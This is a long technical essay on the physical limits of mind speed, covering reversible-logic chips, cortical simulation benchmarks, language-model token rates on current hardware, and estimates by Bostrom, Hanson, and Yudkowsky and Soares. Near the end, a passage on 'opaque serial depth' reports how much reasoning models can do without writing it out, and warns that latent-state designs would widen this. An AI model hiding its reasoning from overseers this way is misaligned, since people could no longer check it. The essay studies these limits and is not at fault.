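Suppose these processors produce as much heat per operation as the originals when they run at the same speed, and that this heat falls in proportion to speed when they run more slowly. Solving the heat and delay conditions again gives a k of about 1.9 million, in a sphere 1.6 metres across that uses about 7.6 megawatts. The mind runs 1.7 times as fast as it would on the original processors and uses a third of the power. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves no room for coolant and ignores the extra steps and memory that reversible logic needs.

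That extra hardware can be a serious drawback. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), converting an ordinary chip to reversible logic is likely to increase its area. For each circuit, the design tool in *RENESIS* compares this kind of overhead with the energy recovered, since not every circuit benefits. A larger machine also has longer signal delays, which can cancel the gain in speed.

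However, chips that run cool enough might need less cooling equipment (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Engineers could then pack them more closely, and data would take less time to travel between them. This could raise k for a machine limited by signal delay, as long as the space saved on cooling exceeds the space taken up by extra processors.

Reversible logic does not speed up a machine that already has adequate cooling. It slows switching, and it cannot make signals travel faster than light.

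### The Ice River chip

Engineers have built adiabatic circuits for decades, but early versions recovered energy imperfectly. Sandia National Laboratories has since designed a type of CMOS logic that it describes as perfectly adiabatic, and has made a test chip. Frank worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s. He now works at Vaire and describes its Ice River chip as the first to contain both reversible logic and a resonant power supply.

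Ice River has 22-nanometre features, well behind the most advanced chips. Its power supply produces a voltage that ramps up, stays level, and then ramps down. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* quotes Earley as saying that the team put most of its effort into the resonator. The chip's logic consists of simple circuits for adding numbers and moving bits along a row.

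Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which is based on a report in EE Times, gives the data frequency of Vaire's chip as 500 megahertz and its energy-recovery factors as 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy in the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary circuit loses all of that energy, so its factor is 1. The share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/F, where F is the factor.

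| Circuit | Recovery factor | Share of energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic | 1 | 0% |
| Ice River adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River capacitor array | 1.77 | 44% |
| Target predicted by simulation | 2 | 50% |

The adder's figure agrees with Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, which reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. The capacitor array does no computing, so its higher figure mainly shows how well the resonator works. Before that test, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, 2025) reported a 50% saving, which matches the simulations but not these measurements.

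These figures measure the energy saved by simple circuits at one speed, and do not show that a complete reversible processor would use less energy than the best conventional one. If a whole machine cut its energy per operation by as much as the adder did, without slowing down, the original heat-and-delay calculation would allow k to be about 12% higher. But the circuits' speed of 500 megahertz is only a sixth to an eighth of an ordinary processor's clock speed.

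Vaire expects its technology to need slightly more silicon and to have lower maximum frequencies. It is aiming for 1 gigahertz in later chips. By the adiabatic formula, doubling the speed of the same circuit would double its heat per operation, so the company will need better circuits to both go faster and recover more energy.

Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News he thinks Vaire is much closer than anyone before it to a practical reversible chip. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, warned the magazine that adiabatic computing is slow and that using more chips to compensate would raise the cost.

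eeNews Europe reported that a second chip would concentrate on the logic and aim for competitive performance, power and area. In April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's early silicon as a proof of concept, not a commercial product. The news that Vaire lists on its website for 2026 includes press coverage and an award for Earley, but no new chip measurements.

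## How fast existing hardware runs brain models and AI models

Nobody can yet run a whole human brain on a computer, so researchers have measured the acceleration factor, k, only for models of small pieces of brain. The fastest reach a k of 10,000. Language models do not copy a brain, but their speed shows how quickly today's hardware can carry out a long chain of dependent steps.

### A square millimetre of cortex

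Most of the measurements use the same test model, published in 2014, which represents every neuron and synapse under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface. It has about 100,000 neurons, a millionth of the number in a human brain, and about a billion synapses. Incoming pulses raise or lower each model neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold.

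*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how research groups competed to run this model faster. The model produces about 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten seconds of model time. Each power figure in the table is that event rate multiplied by k and by the energy the machine uses per event.

| Machine | k | Energy per synaptic event | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards (2018) | 0.05 | 4.4 µJ | 210 W |
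| 12 conventional computers (2018) | 0.4 | 9.9 µJ | 3.9 kW |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards (2019) | 1 | 0.6 µJ | 580 W |
| 2 conventional computers (2022) | 1.9 | 0.48 µJ | 870 W |
| IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs (2022) | 4 | 0.28 µJ | 1.1 kW |
| One graphics processor (2023) | 3.7 | 0.074 µJ | 260 W |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs (2023) | 20 | 0.048 µJ | 920 W |

FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. SpiNNaker is a machine made of many small, low-power processor cores. Its twentyfold gain between 2018 and 2019 came mostly from software that divided the work better, since the chips were of the same type.

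Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) reported in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* that they ran the model faster than real time on a single conventional computer. They wanted this speed to study learning and development, which take hours or days in a living brain. Running many simulations in parallel often can't replace faster simulation, because a researcher needs the result of one experiment to design the next.

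According to Senk and colleagues, the conventional system reached a k of 1.5 with one computer and 1.9 with two. Doubling the hardware made the simulation only about a quarter faster and raised the energy per event by 45%.

These values of k are averages over a whole run. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) points out that true real-time operation is harder, because the machine has to process all the pulses of each time step before the next step is due. The network's activity oscillates, so some steps contain far more pulses than others. A machine that can only just handle the average load will fall behind in the busy steps. An isolated simulation can catch up later, but the delay matters for one that controls a robot.

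Some of the speed also comes from shortcuts that a mind could not use. The test checks only whether the statistics of the simulated activity match reference data, and they still match if every synapse between two groups of neurons has the same strength. The program on the IBM machine also generated the connections from random numbers each time it needed them. This greatly reduces memory traffic, but the synapses cannot learn because the machine does not store them.

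### How often processors must exchange pulses

A digital simulation divides the neurons among many processors. Suppose a pulse from a neuron on one processor takes at least a time d to affect a neuron on another. Each processor can then simulate a stretch of length d on its own, because no pulse sent during that stretch can arrive before it ends. After that, the processors have to exchange pulses before any of them can continue. If each exchange takes a time L by the clock, then

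k ≤ d / L

One short connection between two processors is enough to lower d for the whole machine.

In the cortical model, this interval is 0.1 milliseconds. At k = 100, the machine would have one microsecond to do all the computing and communication for each interval. Senk and colleagues give the delay of InfiniBand, a standard network for supercomputers, as 5 microseconds for an older version and 0.5 for a modern one. Network delay would therefore limit k to 20 on the older network and 200 on the newer one, even if the processors computed instantly.

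Graphics processors have a similar limit even when they work alone. The simulation program GeNN has to start four routines on the processor for every time step, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Each step therefore takes at least 10 microseconds, so k cannot exceed about 10.

neuroAIx runs at a k of 20, completing each 0.1-millisecond step in 5 microseconds. Its designers added long-distance links between the FPGAs so that pulses need fewer hops. Conventional computers running the same model take more than 5 microseconds per step for communication alone.

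A model with longer minimum delays could run faster on the same network. Crossing a synapse takes about a millisecond in the brain. If no pulse between processors had to arrive sooner than that, a network delay of 0.5 microseconds would allow a k of 2,000. The machine would still have to finish its calculations in the remaining time.

Senk and colleagues expect conventional processors to have difficulty reaching a k of 10 without much better algorithms. They consider a k of 100 plausible for designs like SpiNNaker and neuroAIx if engineers rebuild them with smaller transistors. They acknowledge that their projection relies on Dennard's rule, which has become less and less accurate since transistors shrank below the 65-nanometre generation.

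### Analogue neurons

In the BrainScaleS system, developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron has its own analogue circuit. The circuit's voltage changes continuously, without time steps, as the model neuron's would, but 10,000 times as fast. At this speed, the system simulates a day of brain activity in under nine seconds. A silicon wafer holds 384 chips containing these circuits, and pulses travel between the chips through wiring on the wafer.

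So far only a reduced version of the cortical model fits on a wafer. Reducing the number of neurons and synapses can change how a network behaves, so the 2014 model included all of them. BrainScaleS shows that hardware can run neurons at k = 10,000, but not yet that it can run a realistic piece of cortex at that speed.

Individual optical neurons are faster still. Some laser-based devices fire pulses that last less than a nanosecond, about a million times shorter than a biological neuron's. But nobody has connected enough of these devices to reproduce even the square millimetre of cortex.

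Simulations run more slowly as models grow. Senk and colleagues describe a model of the macaque monkey's visual system with 32 brain areas, each represented by an adapted version of the cortical model. Three of the main simulation programs can run it, but all run far slower than real time. Adding learning would slow such models further because the machine would have to keep updating the model's synapses, and even the best current programs cannot simulate learning in large models.

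### Why language models are slow to write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot start on the next token until it has chosen the current one, because each token is part of the input for the next.

Producing one token also takes a sequence of steps, because a large model has dozens of layers and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In each layer, the processor multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of weights, the values that the model learned in training. A processor that keeps the weights in separate memory chips has to read them again for every token.

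Reading from memory is slow compared with arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire 80-gigabyte memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At that speed, one chip would need 42 milliseconds to read the model for each token, or 24 tokens per second, even if the whole model fit in its memory.

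A company can read the weights once and apply them to many users' requests. This raises throughput but not serial speed. To generate one piece of text faster, engineers have to divide the weights among several chips that read at the same time. Each chip then computes only part of each multiplication, and the chips must combine their results before the calculation can continue.

### The fastest possible generation on standard chips

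*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, calculates where this trade-off ends. In its model, the chips synchronise four times per layer, once after each multiplication that depends on the one before, and passing data from one chip to the next takes one microsecond.

The chips combine their results by passing them around a ring twice. For a ring of R chips, this takes 2(R − 1) hops. The most efficient way to divide a large table of weights among N chips is to cut it both lengthwise and crosswise, so each ring contains only about √N of them. The time per token is then

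layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + (reading time on one chip) / N

Using more chips reduces the time spent reading but adds time spent waiting. The next table applies the formula to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which has 80 layers.

| Chips | Reading weights | Waiting for other chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
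| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down, whatever the budget. Even with 26, the chips spend more time waiting for each other than reading data.

Erdil also calculates maximum speeds of 966 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 148 for GPT-3, 86 for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and 56 for GPT-4, whose design had to be estimated from outside reports. The fastest services using Nvidia chips in 2024 reached about 400 tokens per second with the smaller Llama model and 150 with the larger one. These speeds are roughly as expected, since Erdil's formula ignores many sources of delay.

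For large models, the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to the two-thirds power of the hop time and the cube root of the reading time. Making the network eight times as fast would therefore quadruple the speed of text generation, while making memory eight times as fast would only double it. Erdil concludes that communication delay is a bigger obstacle than memory speed when models run on many chips.

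### The LIMINAL study

Researchers at Nvidia examined the same question for future hardware. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, presented a model called LIMINAL, which calculates the time per token as

the longer of (arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

LIMINAL assumes three synchronisations per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a large one. These times are much shorter than those in Erdil's model, so LIMINAL allows higher speeds. On these assumptions, 128 chips of a recent type could run a Llama model with 405 billion parameters at 776 tokens per second. Synchronising the model's 126 layers takes about 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds per token, and reading memory takes nearly all the rest.

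Arithmetic rarely limits speed. When the machine serves only one user or a few, its main arithmetic units are busy at most 1% of the time. Faster memory helps until it is about four times as fast as today's. Beyond that, waiting for synchronisation is the main delay, and even faster memory helps little unless synchronisation takes about one microsecond or less.

Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts, or better algorithms. The latest version of the study, *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), still puts the limit of what hardware alone can achieve at about 10,000. It also reports that its performance model's predictions differ from the speeds of real machines by 7.6% on average.

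In the talk *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam, one of the researchers, gives higher figures, saying that established technology can easily reach 5,000 tokens per second and that 50,000 to 100,000 will need new algorithms. The 5,000 figure is for a model that uses only 5 billion of its 116 billion parameters for each token. The 405-billion-parameter Llama, which uses all its parameters, still reaches only 780. The estimates can also change a lot between versions. For DeepSeek-V3, another large model, the talk gives 2,400 tokens per second on 128 chips, compared with about 660 in the study's first version.

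Running a model at maximum speed for one user takes a lot of energy per token. In one of LIMINAL's examples, slowing the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user lets the machine serve many more users at once and produce almost 30 times as many tokens per watt.

### The fastest speeds in late 2026

The fastest systems either keep their weights in fast memory next to the processing circuits or have them permanently built into the circuits, which avoids reading them from separate memory chips.

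| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | HC1, a chip with the model built in | 17,000 | 0.06 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX rack, company demonstration | 10,996 | 0.09 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX rack, outside benchmark | 3,431 | 0.29 ms |
| Multi-trillion-parameter models | Several trillion | Cerebras wafers | 1,000 to over 2,000 | 0.5 to 1 ms |
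| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 8 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Over 1,000 | Under 1 ms |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | Cerebras wafers | Up to 750 | 1.3 ms |

Taalas makes the HC1, a chip that can run only the one Llama model its designers etched into it. The chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors. Taalas tested its speed on requests with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. To fit the model on the chip, the designers reduced its weights to between 3 and 6 bits. *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for the company, reports that this clearly lowered the quality of the answers. It also reports that the same model runs at about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and 600 on Groq's. The chip maker AMD announced in August 2026 that it was buying Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

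Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack contains 256 chips with about 500 megabytes of fast memory each. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis sent the rack 50 requests, one at a time, each with about 100,000 tokens of context. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second, about four times that of the next-fastest public service. The comparison favours the rack because the other services were handling many customers at once.

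Together, the rack's chips can read 40 million gigabytes per second. If they all shared the work, they could read the model's 31 billion weights, at 8 bits each, in less than a microsecond. In the benchmark, however, each token took 291 microseconds. The chips spend that time working through the layers in order and passing results to each other, at 0.35 microseconds per transfer, so total memory speed is no longer the limit.

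Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer that holds 44 gigabytes of memory. In August 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) announced a service that runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these wafers at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* describes a newer wafer that is up to twice as fast as the previous generation.

Larger models need many wafers. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters and 93 layers. At 4 bits per parameter, each layer is about 16 gigabytes, so a wafer can hold one or two layers and the model needs 59 wafers. The weights stay on their wafers, and each token's intermediate results pass from wafer to wafer, taking about 2 microseconds per hop.

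Each token therefore spends about 118 microseconds travelling between wafers. At 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, that is 12% to 24% of the time per token. Even if computing were instantaneous, this travel would limit the model to about 8,500 tokens per second. While one token is in a later wafer, earlier wafers work on other users' requests.

### Tokens per second and the speed of thought

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read at about 240. An English word is about one and a third tokens, so these rates are about 3.3 and 5.3 tokens per second. At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 225 times as fast as people speak and 140 times as fast as they read. The HC1 writes about 5,100 times as fast as people speak.

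These ratios are poor estimates of k. Speech is only a small part of what a person's brain does, and much human thought never becomes words, while language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes 30,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person ten minutes. At 750 tokens per second, it needs 40 seconds, so it is 15 times as fast as the person on that task, not 225 times.

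The amount of thought in a token also varies between models. The 8-billion-parameter model on the HC1 generates tokens more than 20 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may never reach the answer to a hard problem, however many tokens it generates. A model's speed on a task it can't do isn't evidence of how fast a mind could run.

One token does not always correspond to one pass through the model. NVIDIA ran Llama 4 Maverick with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens in one pass. This and other software improvements made generation four times as fast. Speculative decoding raises the token rate most when the text is easy to predict.

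Another way to compare speeds is to count sequential steps. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so at 17,000 tokens per second the HC1 runs about 540,000 layers per second. Kimi K3 would run 186,000 layers per second at 2,000 tokens per second. If the brain takes about 1,000 neural steps per second, these systems are roughly 540 and 190 times as fast. But nobody knows how much neural activity one layer corresponds to, so these figures are no more reliable than the comparison with speech.

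### The distance from the physical limits

Most of these machines run far below the limit set by the speed of light. Light travels 1.5 kilometres in the 5 microseconds each neuroAIx step takes. If the FPGAs were two metres apart, a signal at light speed could cross between them in 6.7 nanoseconds, and the rule for exchanging pulses every 0.1 milliseconds would allow a k of 15,000 instead of 20. Most of the delay comes from computing and from the electronics that send, route and receive messages.

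BrainScaleS is much closer to the limit. At k = 10,000, it has 10 nanoseconds for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, and light needs 0.67 nanoseconds to cross its 20-centimetre wafer. By the same rule, it could run about 15 times faster if its signals travelled at light speed. Signals in chip wiring are slower than light, so the real margin is smaller.

Erdil's model of language models on standard chips uses a network hop of one microsecond, about 150 times as long as light takes to travel two metres. If each hop took only as long as light does, 6.7 nanoseconds, the formula would give about 5,900 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on some 700 chips, compared with 234 on 26 chips with one-microsecond hops. Better networks could therefore make Llama about 25 times as fast without any improvement in memory.

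The HC1 needs no separate memory or network for its weights. It spends about 1.8 microseconds on each layer, long enough for a signal at a tenth of light speed to cross the chip almost 2,000 times. If each layer counts as one step, its delay ratio is about 0.0005, compared with about 1 for the brain. Its speed probably depends mainly on how many sequential operations each layer requires and how fast the chip's circuits switch. A switch that takes a nanosecond is a million times slower than the femtosecond limit that chemical bonds set for ordinary matter.

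Energy is a bigger problem for brain models. Senk and colleagues estimate that the brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event. BrainScaleS uses about 12 nanojoules, or 16,000 to 630,000 times as much, and neuroAIx uses four times as much as BrainScaleS. The energy recovery that Vaire measured on its Ice River chip would close very little of this gap.

This inefficiency is manageable in small models, since neuroAIx draws less than a kilowatt. But a whole brain has at least 4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second, so an emulation as inefficient as neuroAIx would need about 19 megawatts to run at normal speed and 380 megawatts at k = 20. Under the earlier assumptions about cooling and signal delay, its k could not exceed about 11,000, and reaching that speed would require a machine 260 metres across that used around 220 gigawatts. Communication limits the speed of today's small simulations,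 but power and heat would also seriously limit a whole-brain emulation.

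## Estimates of how far a mind could be accelerated

Published estimates of how fast a mind could run range from ten thousand to a billion times human speed. Most divide the speed of an electronic part by the speed of a biological one. They differ mainly in the number of electronic steps assumed to do the work of one neural event, and few account for heat.

### Bostrom's comparison of parts

In the extract from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom compares neurons, which he says fire at most about 200 times a second, with a 2-gigahertz microprocessor, which is ten million times faster. He also compares nerve signals, which travel at 120 metres per second or less, with light, which is 2.5 million times faster.

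Comparing signal speeds gives a limit on the acceleration factor, k, for a brain-sized machine. This limit is close to the 3 million that follows from Sandberg's figures. The ratio of ten million between component speeds must still be divided by the number of sequential clock cycles needed to simulate one neural firing.

In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom gives examples for two speedups, k. At a k of 10,000, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a k of a million, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since a four-hour afternoon contains 4.6 subjective years at the lower speed and an eight-hour day contains about 900 at the higher one. Bostrom does not claim that a mind could run ten million times faster.

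On Bostrom's 2-gigahertz processor, a speedup k of 10,000 leaves 1,000 cycles for each neuron firing, while a speedup of a million leaves only 10. The higher speed would need faster circuits or a neuron model simple enough to run in 10 cycles.

### Hanson's "top cheap speed"

Robin Hanson's estimate includes a number of steps. In *Scales*, he looks for the "top cheap speed", the highest speed at which the cost of running an emulation is still nearly proportional to its speed. Besides comparing signal speeds, he calculates how quickly a machine could work out a neuron's response:

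1. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react.
2. The fastest known electronic circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds.
3. If a parallel program can compute the neuron's response in 10,000 of these switching times, it takes 15 nanoseconds.
4. Twenty milliseconds divided by 15 nanoseconds is 1.3 million, which Hanson rounds to a million.

Hanson assumes 10,000 cycles because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. The switching time is far shorter than a processor's clock cycle, which has to be long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of transistors. At 3 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 333 picoseconds, so 10,000 cycles take 3.3 microseconds and k falls to 6,000.

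The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of steps.

| Dependent steps per 20-millisecond response | k with 1.5-picosecond steps | k with 3-gigahertz clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 million | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 13 million | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 million | 6,000 |
| 1 million | 13,000 | 60 |

Within each column, k varies by a factor of 10,000, and nobody knows which row describes a faithful emulation. For a brain-sized machine, signal delay rules out the two highest values.

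Hanson's choice of 20 milliseconds also raises the result. A neuron may take that long to respond, but the effect of a pulse can depend on when it arrives within that time. The cortical model that researchers use for speed tests exchanges pulses every 0.1 milliseconds. A program that updated each neuron that often would make 200 updates per response, so 10,000 steps would allow 50 steps for each update. Updating every microsecond would be impossible, because it would allow only half a step for each update. Hanson's estimate therefore holds only if a mind does not depend on the fastest processes inside its cells.

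Hanson has also suggested that costs would rise more and more steeply above the top cheap speed, up to a maximum k of perhaps a billion. At that speed a 20-millisecond response would have to take 20 picoseconds, enough time for only 13 of the fastest switchings in a row. Under the earlier assumptions about cooling and signal delay, the machine could be only 3 millimetres across and would have to use about 700 million times less energy per operation than the brain. If each synaptic event erases one bit, the Landauer bound allows a reduction of only about 17 million times. With the best cooling yet demonstrated, the necessary reduction would be 2.6 million times, which is within that bound. These limits therefore do not strictly rule out a billion, but reaching it would require almost every part of the machine to work near its physical limit at once.

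### How few steps a neuron might need

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the widest range. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, "if not millions or billions".

Only the lowest estimate comes with a calculation. If a transistor switches a billion times a second and a neuron fires a hundred times a second, the transistor can switch ten million times per firing. If it takes 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neural pulse, the machine is still 10,000 times faster than the brain.

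A hundred firings a second is low for the fastest neurons. Wang and colleagues measured an average maximum of 338 firings a second in human fast-spiking cells, which would reduce k to about 3,000. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's earlier paper used 1,000 firings a second, which would reduce k to 1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 switchings generous, because a pulse would need that many only if it went through about a thousand interactions on its way, each depending on the one before. They acknowledge that this covers only the pulse, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that computation takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switchings in a row. If it needed another thousand, k would fall from 10,000 to 5,000.

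Their guess is reasonable for a simple model of a neuron, which multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its synapse, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. A processor that adds the inputs of 1,000 synapses one at a time needs about 1,000 steps. A machine with more hardware can do all the multiplications at once, then add the results in pairs, add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds of addition.

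*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this rule to count the dependent steps in AI models. For the simple neuron, the rule gives 12 steps: one multiplication, ten additions and one comparison. Each step is a chain of perhaps 10 to 30 switchings, so the whole response takes a few hundred switchings. If an arithmetic step takes one nanosecond and the model updates once per millisecond, k could be about 83,000, compared with about 1,000 for the processor that adds one input at a time.

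The faster design needs separate circuits for every synapse, which means at least 10^14 multipliers for a whole brain, and most of them would be idle at any moment. A real neuron is also more complicated than this model. Its branches can process signals before they reach the cell body, and its synapses change as the brain learns. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hard-wired circuits in the simplest device they describe could not learn.

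### Whether cost is proportional to speed

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) argues that the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed or slower to a million times human speed or faster. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that cost rises with speed because an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, though the same amount of memory. At very low speeds, memory becomes the main cost, so slowing the emulation further saves little.

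If the rule holds, a year of thought costs the same at any speed, because running a mind twice as fast means renting twice as much hardware for half as long. Anyone who could afford a slow emulation could then also afford a fast one that does the same work sooner.

Cost stays proportional to speed only while the work can be divided among more processors. Suppose a 3-gigahertz processor needs 10,000 cycles to compute one neuron's response. It can then simulate 6,000 neurons in real time, and a brain with 100 billion neurons needs about 17 million processors. Doubling the number of processors halves the number of neurons each one simulates, which doubles the speedup, k. At a k of 6,000, every neuron has its own processor, and engineers must either split up the work of single neurons or use faster circuits to go further. This limit depends on the number of cycles needed per response, which is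 uncertain.

Faster circuits usually cost more per operation, partly because they may need a higher voltage. Hanson allows for this in *Scales*, noting that the top cheap speed would be lower if energy and cooling were the main constraints. He also expects emulations to use reversible hardware, which produces more heat per operation as it runs faster. Such hardware can follow the rule only as long as a mind can be sped up by adding processors instead of running each one faster.

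Communication can raise the cost even before the processors reach this limit. Suppose engineers divide an emulated brain into cubes, with one processor per cube, and let each processor exchange data only with its neighbours. This is possible in principle because nerve signals are slow enough for the processors to relay them from cube to cube. Halving the width of the cubes gives eight times as many of them, each with an eighth of the work, so the brain can run eight times as fast. Each cube has a quarter of the surface area, but signals cross each part of it eight times as often, so each processor must handle twice as much traffic.

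In this arrangement the traffic per processor grows with the cube root of k, so a thousandfold speedup needs ten times as much capacity per processor and a millionfold speedup needs 100 times as much. The extra capacity would make a fast emulation more expensive than the rule predicts, but would not prevent it from running. Delay is a harder problem because no message can travel faster than light, however many links engineers add.

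AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's internal communication at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second, a measure of how many connections in a network a computer can follow each second. To run a mind a million times faster (k = 10^6), a machine would have to follow between 1.8 × 10^19 and 6.4 × 10^20 connections per second. Even for small brain models, speed may not rise in proportion to the number of computers. Adding a second computer made Senk and colleagues' conventional system only about a quarter faster.

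The prices of fast AI services offer another, rougher test of whether cost is proportional to speed. If it were, each token would cost the same from a fast service as from a slow one. Willison (2026) reported in *7th February 2026* that the AI company Anthropic was charging six times the normal price per token for a version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that ran 2.5 times as fast.

The premium has since fallen. In November 2026 the documentation for Anthropic's *fast mode* listed a price of $80 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times normal speed, twice the normal price of $40 given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a similar service for GPT-5.6 Sol, also up to 2.5 times as fast and at a higher price per token.

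Part of the premium may reflect what customers will pay for speed, but a faster service also costs more per token because it shares the cost of reading the model's weights among fewer customers. In a simplified calculation, Erdil finds that running a model at its maximum speed costs only about three times the minimum price per token. The gap is wider in practice because the network can carry only a limited amount of data between chips.

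An emulation of one person would have its own synapses and could not share them with other customers, so it would have no such saving to lose. These prices are therefore only weak evidence against Hanson's rule for emulations, but they show that the rule fails for today's language models, even for a 2.5-fold speedup.

### Minds unlike brains

An artificial mind that does not copy a brain has no neural responses to reproduce, so these estimates do not apply to it directly. Its speed still depends on how long each step takes and how many steps must run in sequence. It may need fewer sequential steps per thought than a brain, or many more.

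Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the number of arithmetic steps that Google's Gemma 3 models must carry out in sequence for each token. They call this number the opaque serial depth, because it limits how much a model can reason without writing anything down. For the longest text each model can handle, the limit is 4,490 steps for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps in the largest model, because the model can add up long lists of numbers in pairs.

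These figures happen to be close to Hanson's 10,000, but Hanson counts single switchings, while each step here is an arithmetic operation that takes many. A token is also not equivalent to a neural response.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that the depth of openly available models depends mostly on their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's most advanced models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models have therefore become much more capable without many more dependent steps per token.

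However, they often write many more tokens. In the earlier example, a model wrote 30,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person ten minutes. At 11,662 sequential steps per token, that is about 350 million steps. If the brain takes 1,000 neural steps a second, the person takes 600,000. Bostrom's estimate of at most about a hundred sequential operations a second would reduce that to about 60,000. The model's chain of steps is therefore roughly 600 to 6,000 times as long, which cancels part of the advantage of faster electronics. If each arithmetic step took one nanosecond, with no delays from memory or a network, the model would solve the problem in 0.35 seconds, about 1,700 times as fast as the person.

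On the same hardware, a model that reached the same answer in 300 tokens would be 170,000 times as fast as the person. Better reasoning can therefore speed up a model as much as better chips can.

A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them together in repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that Google's diffusion model usually needs 12 to 16 passes and at most 48. Each pass is about 1.1 times as deep as a pass through a comparable ordinary model. An ordinary model writes 100 tokens in 100 passes, so the diffusion model's chain of dependent steps would be about six to eight times shorter for a passage of that length, provided the whole passage fits into one draft.

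Some experimental models pass their internal state directly from one step to the next without turning it into words. Sheffield and colleagues warn that such designs could greatly increase how much reasoning people cannot read. Their effect on speed depends only on the total number of dependent steps, written down or not.

Erdil finds that a language model's speed falls roughly with the square root of its number of parameters, because larger models usually have more layers and take longer to read from memory. A model 100 times as large would run about a tenth as fast on the same type of chip. More capable artificial minds may therefore be slower if they have to be larger.

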